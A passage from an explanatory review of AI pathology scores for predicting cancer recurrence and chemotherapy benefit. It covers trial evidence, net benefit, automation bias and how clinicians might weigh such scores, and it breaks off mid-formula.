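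The model reproduced the genomic result fairly well. Of the 1,097 test patients with low AI scores, only 20 (1.8%) had a genomic score of 26 or more. Of the 289 with high AI scores, 72% had a genomic score of 26 or more, 27% scored 16 to 25, and 1% scored below 16. The remaining 42% of patients had intermediate AI scores and would still need a genomic assay or assessment by the usual clinical criteria.

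The paper reports that chemotherapy reduced the hazard of recurrence, a new cancer or death by 37% in premenopausal women with high AI scores (hazard ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.86). In postmenopausal women with low AI scores, chemotherapy had little or no effect (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.78 to 1.12). The researchers did not calculate these figures by sorting randomised patients by their AI scores.

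TAILORx randomised only women with true scores of 11 to 25, so most patients with high AI scores had chemotherapy without a comparison group. Shamai and colleagues therefore started with all randomised premenopausal women whose true scores were 16 to 25, whatever their AI scores. The hazard ratio was 0.59. Adding a small random sample of women with true scores below 16, to represent the model's errors, raised it to 0.63. For postmenopausal women, they started with true scores of 11 to 25. Adding a few simulated patients with scores of 26 or more lowered the ratio from 0.96 to 0.94.

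The hazard ratios are therefore estimates for groups with a similar mix of true scores, not for patients whom the AI selected. Any other model with the same error rates would have produced nearly the same figures. In their earlier preprint, *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* (2025), Shamai, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they "did not directly test for chemotherapy benefit based on AI predictions alone". Shamai was bolder at a conference that November, calling the model "the first evidence-based predictive test in breast cancer based on digital pathology" (The ASCO Post, *Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk Determined by Deep Learning Model*).

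The main paper reports no test of interaction between the AI score and chemotherapy. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two published hazard ratios (P of about 0.03), but one is for premenopausal women and the other for postmenopausal women. TAILORx had already found that chemotherapy helped younger women more, so the difference can't be attributed to the AI score. A fairer test would compare the effect of chemotherapy at high and low AI scores among randomised women of the same menopausal status.

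Adding a few discordant patients to a group also can't show whether the model harms them. If 1.8% of the group miss a treatment they need, its average outcome hardly changes, however badly those patients do.

Shamai and colleagues chose the risk cut-offs using the training patients and then applied them unchanged to the test patients. But the model's scores tended to be too high at other hospitals, so the researchers multiplied each score by a constant estimated from 100 local patients. A hospital that skipped this step would label too many women as high risk.

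### ArteraAI in NSABP B-20 and SWOG 8814

Artera's score can be tested more directly, because two old trials randomised chemotherapy across the whole range of risk. In NSABP B-20, women with node-negative cancer took tamoxifen, an endocrine drug, either alone or with chemotherapy. Geyer, Filipits and colleagues calculated the score from the surviving slides and presented the results in December 2025.

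The score was clearly prognostic, as women in the high-risk group had about four times the hazard of distant metastasis of those in the low-risk group. But in the trial as a whole, the effect of chemotherapy did not vary significantly with the score, whether the researchers used the continuous score or two categories. They then divided the women by age.

| Women aged 50 and over | Ten-year distant metastasis, tamoxifen alone | With chemotherapy |
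|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5% | 7% |
| Intermediate or high risk | 21% | 10% |

In these women the interaction was significant (P = .01). In younger women it was not, and chemotherapy helped both risk groups.

The 52% reduction that Artera publicised comes from the bottom row of this table. Artera's summary omits the negative result for the whole trial, and Geyer and colleagues call the age analysis exploratory. They report at least four interaction tests, and if none of the effects were real, the chance of at least one reaching P = .01 would be around 4%. That is fairly strong evidence, and the age pattern fits later results from TAILORx and RxPONDER. The pattern still needs confirmation in another trial that specifies the age limit and cut-off in advance.

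For comparison, Soonmyung Paik and colleagues reported in 2006 a significant interaction between the 21-gene score and chemotherapy in B-20 (P = 0.038), without dividing patients by age. They probably overestimated the interaction somewhat, because they had used some of the same patients to develop the assay. Artera did not use B-20 to train its score.

SWOG 8814 could have provided the confirmation. Corey Speers, who presented the analysis, said in The Pathologist's *ASCO 2026* (2026) that the team used a locked model with the same cut-offs as before and again combined the intermediate and high groups. In low-risk women, the disease-free survival curves with and without chemotherapy overlapped. In the combined higher-risk group, chemotherapy reduced recurrence by 23%, and by 26% among those with one to three affected nodes.

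Speers gave no interaction test or confidence intervals. The 23% reduction is also close to the overall effect of chemotherapy in SWOG 8814, where the published hazard ratio was 0.76. The claim that the score is predictive therefore depends on chemotherapy having no effect in low-risk women, and overlapping curves in a small group are weak evidence of no effect. Speers also describes the score as already "validated" for predicting chemotherapy benefit in B-20, which overstates an exploratory finding in older women.

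| Study | Interaction test | Cut-offs | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamai and colleagues, TAILORx | None in the main paper | Chosen on training patients, then fixed | Mostly taxane or anthracycline combinations, still in use |
| ArteraAI, B-20 | Not significant overall; P = .01 at age 50 and over | Three risk groups, two of them combined | Methotrexate and fluorouracil, with or without cyclophosphamide |
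| ArteraAI, SWOG 8814 | No result in Speers's summary | Same cut-offs, same combination | Cyclophosphamide, doxorubicin and fluorouracil |

B-20 and SWOG 8814 recruited patients around 1990. Modern chemotherapy prevents more recurrences than the B-20 drugs did, so a low-risk woman who would have gained nothing then might gain a little now. Endocrine therapy has also improved, which leaves less risk for chemotherapy to remove. It's hard to say which change matters more without testing the score in a newer trial.

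Artera's breast test report nonetheless includes a graph of the expected benefit of chemotherapy at different scores, based on B-20. Such a graph can be accurate even if the score is only prognostic, but a woman reading it could easily assume that researchers have shown how well chemotherapy works at her score.

The prostate evidence is stronger. In 2023 Daniel Spratt and colleagues tested whether an AI marker could predict benefit from short-term hormone therapy, using RTOG 9408, a randomised trial they had not used for training. Hormone therapy cut the hazard of distant metastasis by 66% in marker-positive men and by a non-significant 8% in marker-negative men. The interaction between marker status and treatment was significant in the trial as a whole (P = 0.01). *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker* (2025) extends the approach to the choice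 between long and short courses of hormone therapy, using data from six randomised radiotherapy trials.

All of these studies applied AI to patients whose treatment had ended years earlier. No completed trial appears to have used an AI recurrence score to assign treatment in breast cancer. Three more teams presented AI tools at the 2026 oncology meeting, including one for predicting chemotherapy benefit, but they also used stored TAILORx samples (ECOG-ACRIN, 2026). Shamai has said his group is starting a trial in India to validate its model further, but it isn't clear whether that trial will use the AI score to assign treatment.

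### Net benefit and the decision threshold

Without a trial, researchers can estimate whether treating by a score would be worthwhile by calculating its **net benefit**:

NB = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p* is the decision threshold. Among patients the score would select for treatment, TP (true positives) is the number whose cancer would return if untreated, and FP (false positives) is the number who would stay well anyway. Someone with a threshold of 10% is willing to accept nine unnecessary treatments to treat one cancer that would return, so each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

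Take 1,000 patients like those in Artera's validation study. About 349 would be in the High category, with a ten-year risk of distant metastasis of 16.6%, and 651 in the Low category, with a risk of 2.8%. Treating only the High category gives 58 true positives and 291 false positives. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is

58/1,000 − (291/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.026,

or 26 per 1,000. This is as good as treating 26 patients whose cancer would return and nobody else. It doesn't mean that 26 patients avoid metastasis, because chemotherapy prevents only some recurrences.

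| Decision threshold | Treat the High category | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52 | 57 | 0 |
| 10% | 26 | −26 | 0 |
| 20% | −15 | −155 | 0 |

For a patient with a threshold of 2%, having chemotherapy regardless of the score is slightly better than following the score, because even Low patients have a higher risk than that. For a patient with a threshold of 20%, it is better not to have chemotherapy. The categories are useful only for thresholds between 2.8% and 16.6%. If chemotherapy prevents 30% of metastases, that range covers patients who would accept chemotherapy for a minimum benefit of between 0.8 and 5 percentage points.

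These figures are optimistic because they use the same patients who supplied the percentages, and the 12.4% risk among High patients on endocrine therapy alone would lower the top of the useful range. "Treat everyone" and "treat no one" are also easy to outperform. A doctor would want to know whether Artera's score has a higher net benefit than tumour size, grade and nodal status, or than the 21-gene score.

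According to the FDA's summary, Artera chose its cut-off based on group size, statistical power and interpretability, using data from 946 patients held back from training and from patients in two other trials, NSABP B-14 and B-39. The company did not base the cut-off on any decision threshold.

The cut-off could still match some patients' thresholds by chance. On the earlier straight-line estimate, the risk at the cut-off of 30 is about 5%, which suits a patient who would accept chemotherapy for a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. A patient who wants a gain of at least 3 points has a threshold of 10%, or a score of about 36. If scores are spread evenly between 30 and 50, around one patient in twelve falls between 30 and 36. A patient in that range with a 10% threshold would be reported as "High" even though chemotherapy offers less than they want.

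No single cut-off suits everyone, since a woman with heart disease may want a larger benefit before accepting treatment than a healthy woman of the same age would. The percentage is therefore more useful than the category, provided it is well calibrated.

### How an accurate model can cause harm

Net benefit calculations assume that patients with high risk scores should be treated. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) use an example from radiotherapy to show what can go wrong when that assumption is false. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so an accurate model gives them a poor prognosis, and doctors may decide that treatment isn't worthwhile. But fast-growing tumours may respond best to radiotherapy. The untreated patients then die early, as the model predicted.

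Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients, all of whom used to receive a treatment.

| Group | Patients | Recurrences when everyone is treated | Recurrences when only the better-prognosis group is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prognosis | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Worse prognosis | 500 | 300 | 400 |
| AUC of the model | | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Withholding treatment from the worse-prognosis group causes 100 extra recurrences. It also raises the model's AUC, because it widens the gap in recurrence rates between the groups. A hospital that checked only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

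When doctors act on a recurrence score, it usually looks less accurate because treatment prevents some of the relapses it predicted. This happened with the 21-gene score in TAILORx, even though using the score helped patients. A score could still be self-fulfilling if doctors decided, for example, that an elderly patient with a very high score would relapse whatever they did, and so withheld treatment.

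Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated before doctors start using it to choose treatment, and equally well calibrated afterwards, then using it has not changed outcomes. Either doctors gave the same treatments as before, or the changes they made had no effect. Good calibration in new patients is still essential for informing a decision, but it can't show that the decision was right.

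### Whether new trials are needed

The strongest reason to require new trials is that an AI score matters most when it disagrees with current practice, and there is little evidence on how to treat patients for whom the two disagree. Nancy Lin, an oncologist at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, described a relevant group in AJMC's *AI Model Challenges Genomic Classifiers in Early Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026). Artera's score rated 34% of patients with 21-gene scores of 11 to 25 as high risk. These high-risk patients had a ten-year risk of distant metastasis of 11.4%, compared with 2.6% for the others.

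Lin suggests that patients with high AI scores might benefit from added chemotherapy or longer endocrine therapy. But TAILORx found that women over 50 with 21-gene scores in this range gained almost nothing from chemotherapy on average. Those with high Artera scores could be an exception. They could equally well have slow-growing tumours that relapse late and respond poorly to chemotherapy, in which case giving it would only add side effects.

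The main objection to new trials is the time they take. TAILORx began enrolling patients in 2006 and reported its main results in 2018, and OPTIMA took from 2017 to 2026. To detect a 30% reduction in distant metastasis with 80% power, a new trial in the patients Lin describes would need about 250 metastases. At a risk of 11.4% without chemotherapy, it would have to screen about 11,000 patients and follow roughly 2,500 of them for ten years. By then the company would probably have replaced its software, and doctors might be using different drugs.

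Researchers can store the slides and run later versions of the software on them, so the point about software is weaker than it sounds. New drugs are a more serious problem, but they also make evidence from the 1990s less relevant.

Shamai and colleagues suggest another way to avoid the delay. They argue that a model that predicts the 21-gene score can "inherit" the assay's validation from trials such as TAILORx. If two tests nearly always agree, replacing one with the other should barely change treatment or outcomes. The assay costs about $3,500 in the United States, and fewer than 5% of patients in low- and middle-income countries get it. In India, about 85% of patients with this type of cancer have chemotherapy.

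This argument is fairly convincing for postmenopausal women with low AI scores. About 18 in 1,000 of them would have a true score of 26 or more. Suppose the ten-year risk of distant recurrence for those 18 is 25% without chemotherapy, and that chemotherapy cuts the hazard by 56%, the estimate from B-20 that Shamai and colleagues use. Skipping chemotherapy would then cause about two extra distant recurrences per 1,000 women with low AI scores. Many patients would reasonably accept that risk if the alternative were chemotherapy for nearly everyone, but there is less reason to take it where a genomic assay is available and affordable.

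Concordance with the 21-gene assay can't show that an AI score is better than the assay. The AI score can only improve on the assay in patients for whom the two disagree, and the assay's trials don't establish that the AI is right about those patients. Artera and Ataraxis both trained their scores on recurrence instead of the 21-gene result, so neither can rely on the argument from concordance.

Companies have made too little use of stored slides from existing trials, which could provide evidence sooner than a new trial and stronger evidence than concordance alone. TAILORx, RxPONDER, MINDACT and OPTIMA all include patients with similar genomic results who were treated differently, with more modern drugs than in B-20. Researchers could run a locked score on the slides, with the cut-off and interaction test fixed in advance, and have an answer within months. TAILORx could show whether women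 with intermediate 21-gene scores and high AI scores benefited from chemotherapy, which is the question Lin's results raise. Because these trials randomised few patients with high genomic scores, they can't show whether such patients can safely skip chemotherapy because of a low AI score. That would take a new trial. Until then, a low AI score is not a good enough reason to overrule a high genomic result.

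## Studies of how clinicians respond to risk scores

A recurrence-risk score affects patients only through what clinicians do with it. When the FDA placed ArteraAI Prostate in class II, it expected doctors to consider other information alongside the score. This protects patients from a wrong score only if doctors notice that it is wrong. Most studies of clinicians record whether a test result changes the treatment plan. Fewer deliberately give clinicians some wrong advice, and these nearly always involve tasks other than predicting recurrence.

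### Treatment plans before and after a test

In a decision-impact study, doctors record their treatment plan before and after seeing a test result. The largest recent example concerns the Breast Cancer Index (BCI), a genomic assay that helps doctors decide whether a patient should continue endocrine therapy beyond five years. *Could a Genomic Test Spare You Extra Years of Hormone Therapy?* (Feldman, 2026) reports that doctors changed their recommendation for 42% of nearly 3,000 patients. About two-thirds of the changes were against continuing. *Breast Cancer Index influences extended endocrine therapy choice* (Friedman, 2026) reports that the number of physicians who reported high confidence in their decision rose by nearly 25%. Some accounts, including OncLive's (2026), say that about four in ten oncologists changed their recommendations, but Feldman's figure counts patients, and one oncologist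 may have treated many of them.

Other tests have changed plans at similar rates. In *MammaPrint guides treatment decisions in breast Cancer*, doctors changed treatment for 24% of 358 patients after seeing results from MammaPrint and a companion test. In *The clinical utility of a 7-gene biosignature on radiation therapy decision making*, Shah, Whitworth and colleagues studied women with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Doctors changed their advice on radiotherapy for 38% of them.

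How often doctors change their plans depends on how often a test disagrees with them and how much they trust it, so these figures don't show that the new plans were better. A worthless test can still lead doctors to change many plans. If a laboratory tossed a coin for each patient and reported "treat" or "don't treat", doctors who trusted the result completely would change about half of their plans.

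The BCI is open to real doubt of this kind. The Ontario guideline *Clinical Utility of Multigene Profiling Assays in Early-Stage Invasive Breast Cancer* cites three trials in which patients with a high BCI result benefited from longer endocrine therapy. But an analysis of NSABP B-42, the trial behind MI Clarity, was negative, and the guideline's working group made only a weak recommendation for the test. In the registry, doctors first favoured continuing therapy for roughly 800 patients and then advised against it. That advice may still have been sound, since the BCI also estimates the risk of late recurrence, but the registry's before-and-after figures can't show whether it was. The test's maker was also closely involved in the registry. ASCO's disclosures for an earlier registry report show that the lead researcher had given paid talks for the company and that a co-author worked there.

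Clinicians' increased confidence after seeing a risk score is weak evidence that the score helps them. In *A UK prospective multicentre decision impact, decision conflict and economic evaluation*, oncologists became more confident in 55% of cases after seeing the 21-gene score and less confident in 12%. In *Strong impact of MammaPrint and BluePrint on treatment decisions*, the share of recommendations doctors made with high or complete confidence rose from 68.6% to 85.1%. But people often become more confident when they get more information, whether or not it helps them. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, some of them practising clinicians, a patient's case history in four instalments. Their confidence in their answers about the patient rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%.

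A few studies measure more than clinicians' treatment plans and confidence. OncLive describes a Spanish study of HER2DX, a genomic test for HER2-positive breast cancer, in which oncologists changed treatment for 48% of 297 patients, usually to a milder one. Patients whose treatment changed were about as likely as the others to have no invasive cancer left at surgery. This is somewhat reassuring, though the two groups may have differed from the start.

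Doctors who see the same risk score can also recommend different treatments. *How to Tackle Discordance in Adjuvant Chemotherapy Recommendations* compared the recommendations of treating doctors with those of five invited oncologists for the same 201 patients. The doctors did not always agree about chemotherapy, even when they all knew the 21-gene score.

### An AI score in prostate cancer

The most detailed decision-impact study of an AI score is ASTuTE, an Australian trial of the ArteraAI Prostate Test. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 200 men, who all had intermediate-risk cancer and were due to have radiotherapy. Doctor and patient each recorded a preference on whether to add a short course of hormone therapy, then agreed on a plan. After the test, they reviewed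 the man's ten-year risk of distant metastasis and a prediction of whether hormone therapy would help him, then repeated these steps.

The plan changed for 55 men (27.5%), and 52 of them dropped hormone therapy.

| Test's prediction | Men | Hormone therapy planned before the test | Hormone therapy planned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| No benefit | 170 | 59 | 12 |
| All | 200 | 74 | 25 |

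After the test, 85.5% of treatment plans matched its prediction, up from 63% before. However, the test predicted no benefit from hormone therapy for 85% of the men, so a doctor who never gave it would have matched the prediction 85% of the time.

The men and their doctors seem to have been guided more by the absolute risk. Of the 30 men whom the test expected to benefit, 17 declined hormone therapy. Their median ten-year risk of metastasis was 2.5%, compared with 5.1% for the 13 who accepted. If hormone therapy cuts the risk by about two-thirds in such men, as in the earlier analysis of RTOG 9408, it would lower the ten-year risk by about 1.7 percentage points for those who declined and 3.4 for those who accepted. This is a sensible way to use a risk estimate, but it means that a wrong percentage would have led directly to wrong decisions. Nobody yet knows how these men's outcomes will compare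 with their predicted risks.

ASTuTE had no control group, so some men might have changed their minds after a second conversation even without the test. Before the test, doctors favoured hormone therapy for 46% of the men, but only 30% of the men wanted it. A report of "no benefit" may have made it easier for doctors to agree to what their patients already preferred. Wegener and colleagues, two of whom work for Artera, acknowledge that the trial's novelty and the hospital network's partnership with the company could have influenced the results.

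More such studies have begun or are planned. *Registry launches to assess real-world clinical utility of ArteraAI Prostate Test* (Clarke, 2026) reports that Artera's DIRECT-AI registry enrolled its first patient in August. It will first record changes in treatment and confidence. Artera's *Direct AI Registry* says the company will also collect health outcomes at two and five years. If the men resemble those in ASTuTE, only about 25 in 1,000 would develop metastases within ten years, and fewer within five, so the registry would have to be large to show much about the score. In breast cancer, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Decision Impact Study of PreciseDx Breast (PDxBRUTILITY)* lists a planned study of PreciseBreast as not yet enrolling.

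### Experiments with wrong advice

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes acting on wrong advice from failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A doctor using a recurrence score might give chemotherapy because of a false "High", or never mention it to a patient because of a false "Low".

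The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a very large effect. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

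| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists made fewer mistakes after a wrong suggestion, but even the very experienced were wrong more often than right. They made these mistakes while looking at the image they had to judge. The effect may be smaller in practice, where decisions affect real patients and doctors can learn over time how far to trust a tool.

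Pathology experiments have found less automation bias. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their performance overall. The rate of automation bias, in which an expert abandoned a correct estimate for wrong advice, was 7%. This measure excludes experts whose estimates were already wrong and became less accurate. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

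*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also examines anchoring, in which a suggested number pulls a person's own estimate towards it. The paper concludes that automation bias was probably not the main bias affecting AI-assisted decisions. Anchoring could easily affect how doctors use recurrence scores. For example, a doctor who would have guessed a risk of 15% might see a score of 5% and settle on 8%, without feeling that the software had overruled them.

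AI advice can improve average accuracy and still harm the patients for whom it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If the AI were right nine times in ten, their accuracy would rise by about 11.6 points on average. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* likewise suggests that junior doctors gain the most from correct advice and lose the most from incorrect advice.

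Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice. The radiography study gave participants heatmaps that marked areas of the image, and wrong advice still reduced their accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided. Recurrence scores are very hard to check, and the review reports that people defer more to software when its output is hard to check.

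By contrast, AI changed few decisions in a study where pathologists could check its output by looking again at the cells it flagged. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* found that the AI changed pathologists' reports in 21 of 386 cases, and only five of those changes could have affected a patient's care. In one case, the pathologist thought a tiny area was probably benign but expected the AI to flag it. The AI did, and the diagnosis became low-grade cancer. An oncologist can't check a predicted 2.5% risk of metastasis in the same way, because the risk isn't visible on a slide.

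### Clinical judgement and statistical prediction

To catch a wrong score, a doctor needs a fairly good estimate of their own. Research on how accurate clinicians' estimates are goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with simple formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, mostly of mental health studies, found that formulas had an advantage of about 13%.

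Small tests in cancer care have had similar results. In 2005 Michelle Specht and colleagues asked 17 breast cancer specialists to judge which of 33 patients had cancer in additional lymph nodes. The specialists' judgments had an AUC of 0.54, close to chance, compared with 0.72 for a formula. Doctors also tend to be too optimistic about survival. Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont reported in 2000 that only 20% of doctors' survival estimates for 468 hospice patients were accurate to within a third, and 63% were too long. Doctors who had known a patient longer were less accurate.

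In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave 51 oncologists descriptions of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated how long each patient would live, saw a prediction that supposedly came from an algorithm and then estimated again. At first, 54.9% of their estimates were accurate, meaning within a third of a benchmark from a published prognostic index. Accuracy rose by 20.9 percentage points after they saw the prediction.

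The improvement is less impressive than it looks because, when the prediction was a number of months, it was a range centred on the benchmark, so an oncologist who copied it would count as accurate. The experiment shows that oncologists will adopt a number from an algorithm, and they might well have adopted a wrong one too. Accuracy barely changed (up 2.0 points, 95% confidence interval −11.1 to 15.0) when the algorithm only compared a patient's prognosis with that of the oncologist's other patients instead of giving a number of months. A report that gives the risk only as "High" may also do little to improve accuracy.

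The older research probably applies partly to recurrence, which depends on many weak clues that formulas are good at combining consistently. But that research supports only validated formulas, and a score that overstates every patient's risk twofold could easily be worse than an oncologist's guess. Most of these studies also compared a clinician alone with a formula alone, so they don't establish whether clinicians improve a score when they adjust it. That depends on the rules clinicians follow and on what information they have that the software lacks.

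### Rejecting good advice

If a score is usually more accurate than a doctor's own estimate, ignoring it can also harm patients. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term **algorithm aversion** in 2015 for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

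It's hard to tell how common this is in cancer care. In the MammaPrint study, doctors had planned chemotherapy for 62 patients whom the test then classed as low risk, and they kept it in the plan for 18 of them. The test classed as high risk another 63 patients whose plans did not include chemotherapy, and doctors still left it out for 22 of them. Some of these doctors may have distrusted the test. Others may have had good reasons, such as a patient's heart disease or strong preference, so counting how often doctors override a score doesn't show whether they were right.

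Even when doctors accept a prediction, they may not change treatment. In the lung cancer experiment, the oncologists' survival estimates moved closer to the benchmark, but their recommendations on palliative care and advance care planning hardly changed. This need not reflect aversion to the prediction, because guidelines recommend both for patients with advanced cancer, whether they are likely to live five months or 35.

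### What oncologists want from AI

In a survey of 204 US oncologists that Andrew Hantel and colleagues published in 2024, about 85% said oncologists must be able to explain an AI model before using it in the clinic. Only 23% said the same of patients. If AI recommended a different treatment from their own choice, 37% said they would present both options and let the patient decide, which was the most common answer.

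This respects patients' wishes but may leave them with a decision they're poorly placed to make, because they usually can't tell whether the doctor or the software is more likely to be right. The experiments also give little support to the demand for explanations, since explanations often failed to stop people from following wrong advice. An explanation can still help if it leads the doctor to something they can check, such as a wrong tumour size in the software's input.

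Most of the oncologists (91%) said that developers should be responsible for legal problems caused by AI, and 47% said that physicians should be. About 77% agreed that oncologists have a duty to protect patients from biased AI, but only 28% felt confident that they could tell how well a model's training data represented their patients. The questions were about AI in general, so oncologists who use a particular recurrence score every week might answer differently.

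### Loss of skill

Doctors may also become worse at a task once they are used to AI help. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. But the study was observational, so changes in workload or in which patients had AI-assisted procedures could explain some of the difference.

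Much of the other writing on this subject relies on opinion. For example, *Large language models in emergency medicine education* draws partly on viewpoint articles and surveys to warn that AI could weaken trainees' diagnostic reasoning.

Finding a growth on a moving video is a visual skill that doctors practise daily, so the Polish result may not transfer to estimating recurrence risk. Oncologists may also have less skill to lose in estimating risk, since doctors have done poorly in tests of prognosis. The greater danger may be to tumour grading. A pathologist's grade is one of the few independent checks on a slide-based score, and it would become less useful if pathologists graded less carefully because they expected the software to assess the tumour.

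### Whether a clinician would catch a wrong score

A clinician can probably catch errors that are large or have a visible cause. If a report lists a 3 mm tumour when the pathologist measured 3 cm, anyone who reads both documents can see the mistake. An oncologist should also question a very low score for a large, high-grade tumour that has spread to several lymph nodes.

Smaller errors are much harder to notice. An oncologist cannot tell from the slide or the patient that a reported risk of 8% should be 16%, and both numbers are plausible for many women. Radiologists often missed wrong suggestions about mammograms they were looking at, so there is little reason to expect oncologists to be better at catching errors in a ten-year prediction.

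Clinicians are also unlikely to learn from experience whether a score is accurate. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days, but an oncologist may wait years to learn whether a cancer has returned, and one patient's outcome is almost no evidence of whether her stated risk was right. Suppose a score gives 30 women a ten-year risk of 3% when their true risk is 6%. If the score were right, their oncologist would expect about one recurrence. At the true risk, there is still a 46% chance of one or none, so the oncologist could follow all 30 women for a decade and have no reason to doubt the score.

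Indirect evidence suggests that clinician review is not a reliable safeguard against a miscalibrated recurrence score. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave oncologists deliberately wrong recurrence scores, though one would be cheap compared with a treatment trial. Researchers could take patient records from a finished trial, show some oncologists the correct score and others a score half or double that value, and compare their treatment recommendations. They could also count how many oncologists questioned the altered scores.

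## Weighing a score against clinical judgement

A clinician usually can't tell from a risk percentage alone that it is wrong, but can check what went into it and what it leaves out. Artera warns doctors on its tools' labels to use the score with a complete standard-of-care evaluation, but the FDA's summaries don't cover how to combine the two. The following procedure is one way to do so, and although nobody appears to have tested it in patients, each step guards against a known kind of error.

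1. Check that the patient fits the intended use. ArteraAI Breast is for adults who have had surgery, no earlier treatment for the tumour and at most three affected nodes. Artera's validation study also left out tumours that had grown into the skin or chest wall. The FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate only for men aged 55 or over, so a result for a 50-year-old would be an extrapolation.
2. Check the image and the inputs. The doctor should compare the age, tumour size and nodal status that the laboratory entered with the pathology report. A match doesn't prove that the slide is the right one, because staff could still have attached another patient's image.
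3. Read the absolute risk with its interval, not only the category. For ArteraAI Breast's High category, the ten-year risk of distant metastasis is 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.8% to 21.5%. The FDA lists the contents of the patient report without mentioning intervals, so a doctor may have to look them up.
4. List what the model already used.
5. Adjust the risk only for information the model lacked.
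6. Convert the risk into an expected benefit, by multiplying it by the treatment's relative effect.
7. Decide with the patient, who knows how much benefit would make the side effects worthwhile.

Writing down a rough estimate of the risk before opening the report may also help. If the score differs from that estimate by a factor of two or three, the doctor should repeat the first two steps. Averaging the two numbers would hide any data-entry error.

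### Double counting

Suppose a woman with one affected node has a reported ten-year risk of 16.6%. Her oncologist knows that affected nodes roughly double the rate of recurrence, so he raises the estimate to 30%. But the software had already used her nodal status, so he has counted it twice. If chemotherapy prevents 30% of metastases, her expected benefit appears to rise from 5 percentage points to 9, and she might accept treatment because of the 4 points added by mistake.

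This mistake is easy to make because it feels like careful practice. Every standard-of-care evaluation includes nodal status, so a doctor who followed the label warning by adding up every risk factor would routinely make this mistake.

Tumour grade is a less obvious example. Pathologists grade breast cancer by how well it forms glands, how irregular its nuclei are and how many cells are dividing. ArteraAI Breast analyses the slide on which all three features appear, although nobody enters the grade itself. PreciseBreast measures the three features directly. A clinician who raised the risk again for a high grade would probably count much of the same information twice.

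| Fact about the patient | Already in the ArteraAI Breast score? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Age, tumour size, nodal status | Yes, as direct inputs | Check the values, but don't adjust |
| Grade, dividing cells | Probably, through the slide | Don't adjust without a study that also included the score |
| 21-gene score | Partly, since both reflect the biology of the same tumour | Use the observed risk for the combination, if someone has published it |
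| Declining endocrine therapy | No, since all validation patients received it | Adjust, using results from randomised trials |
| Serious heart disease | No | Leave the risk of metastasis alone, but reconsider benefit and harm |

The right adjustment to a score can differ even between products with nearly the same name. The FDA-authorised ArteraAI Prostate bases its score only on the slide, so a doctor could reasonably raise the risk estimate for a man with a very high PSA. The laboratory-run ArteraAI Prostate Test also uses clinical data, as Aldea and colleagues note, so the same adjustment could count PSA twice.

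### Adjusting for new information

If a doctor learns something the model lacked, and a study has measured its effect as a hazard ratio (HR) among patients with the same score, the adjustment is

new risk = 1 − (1 − reported risk)^HR.

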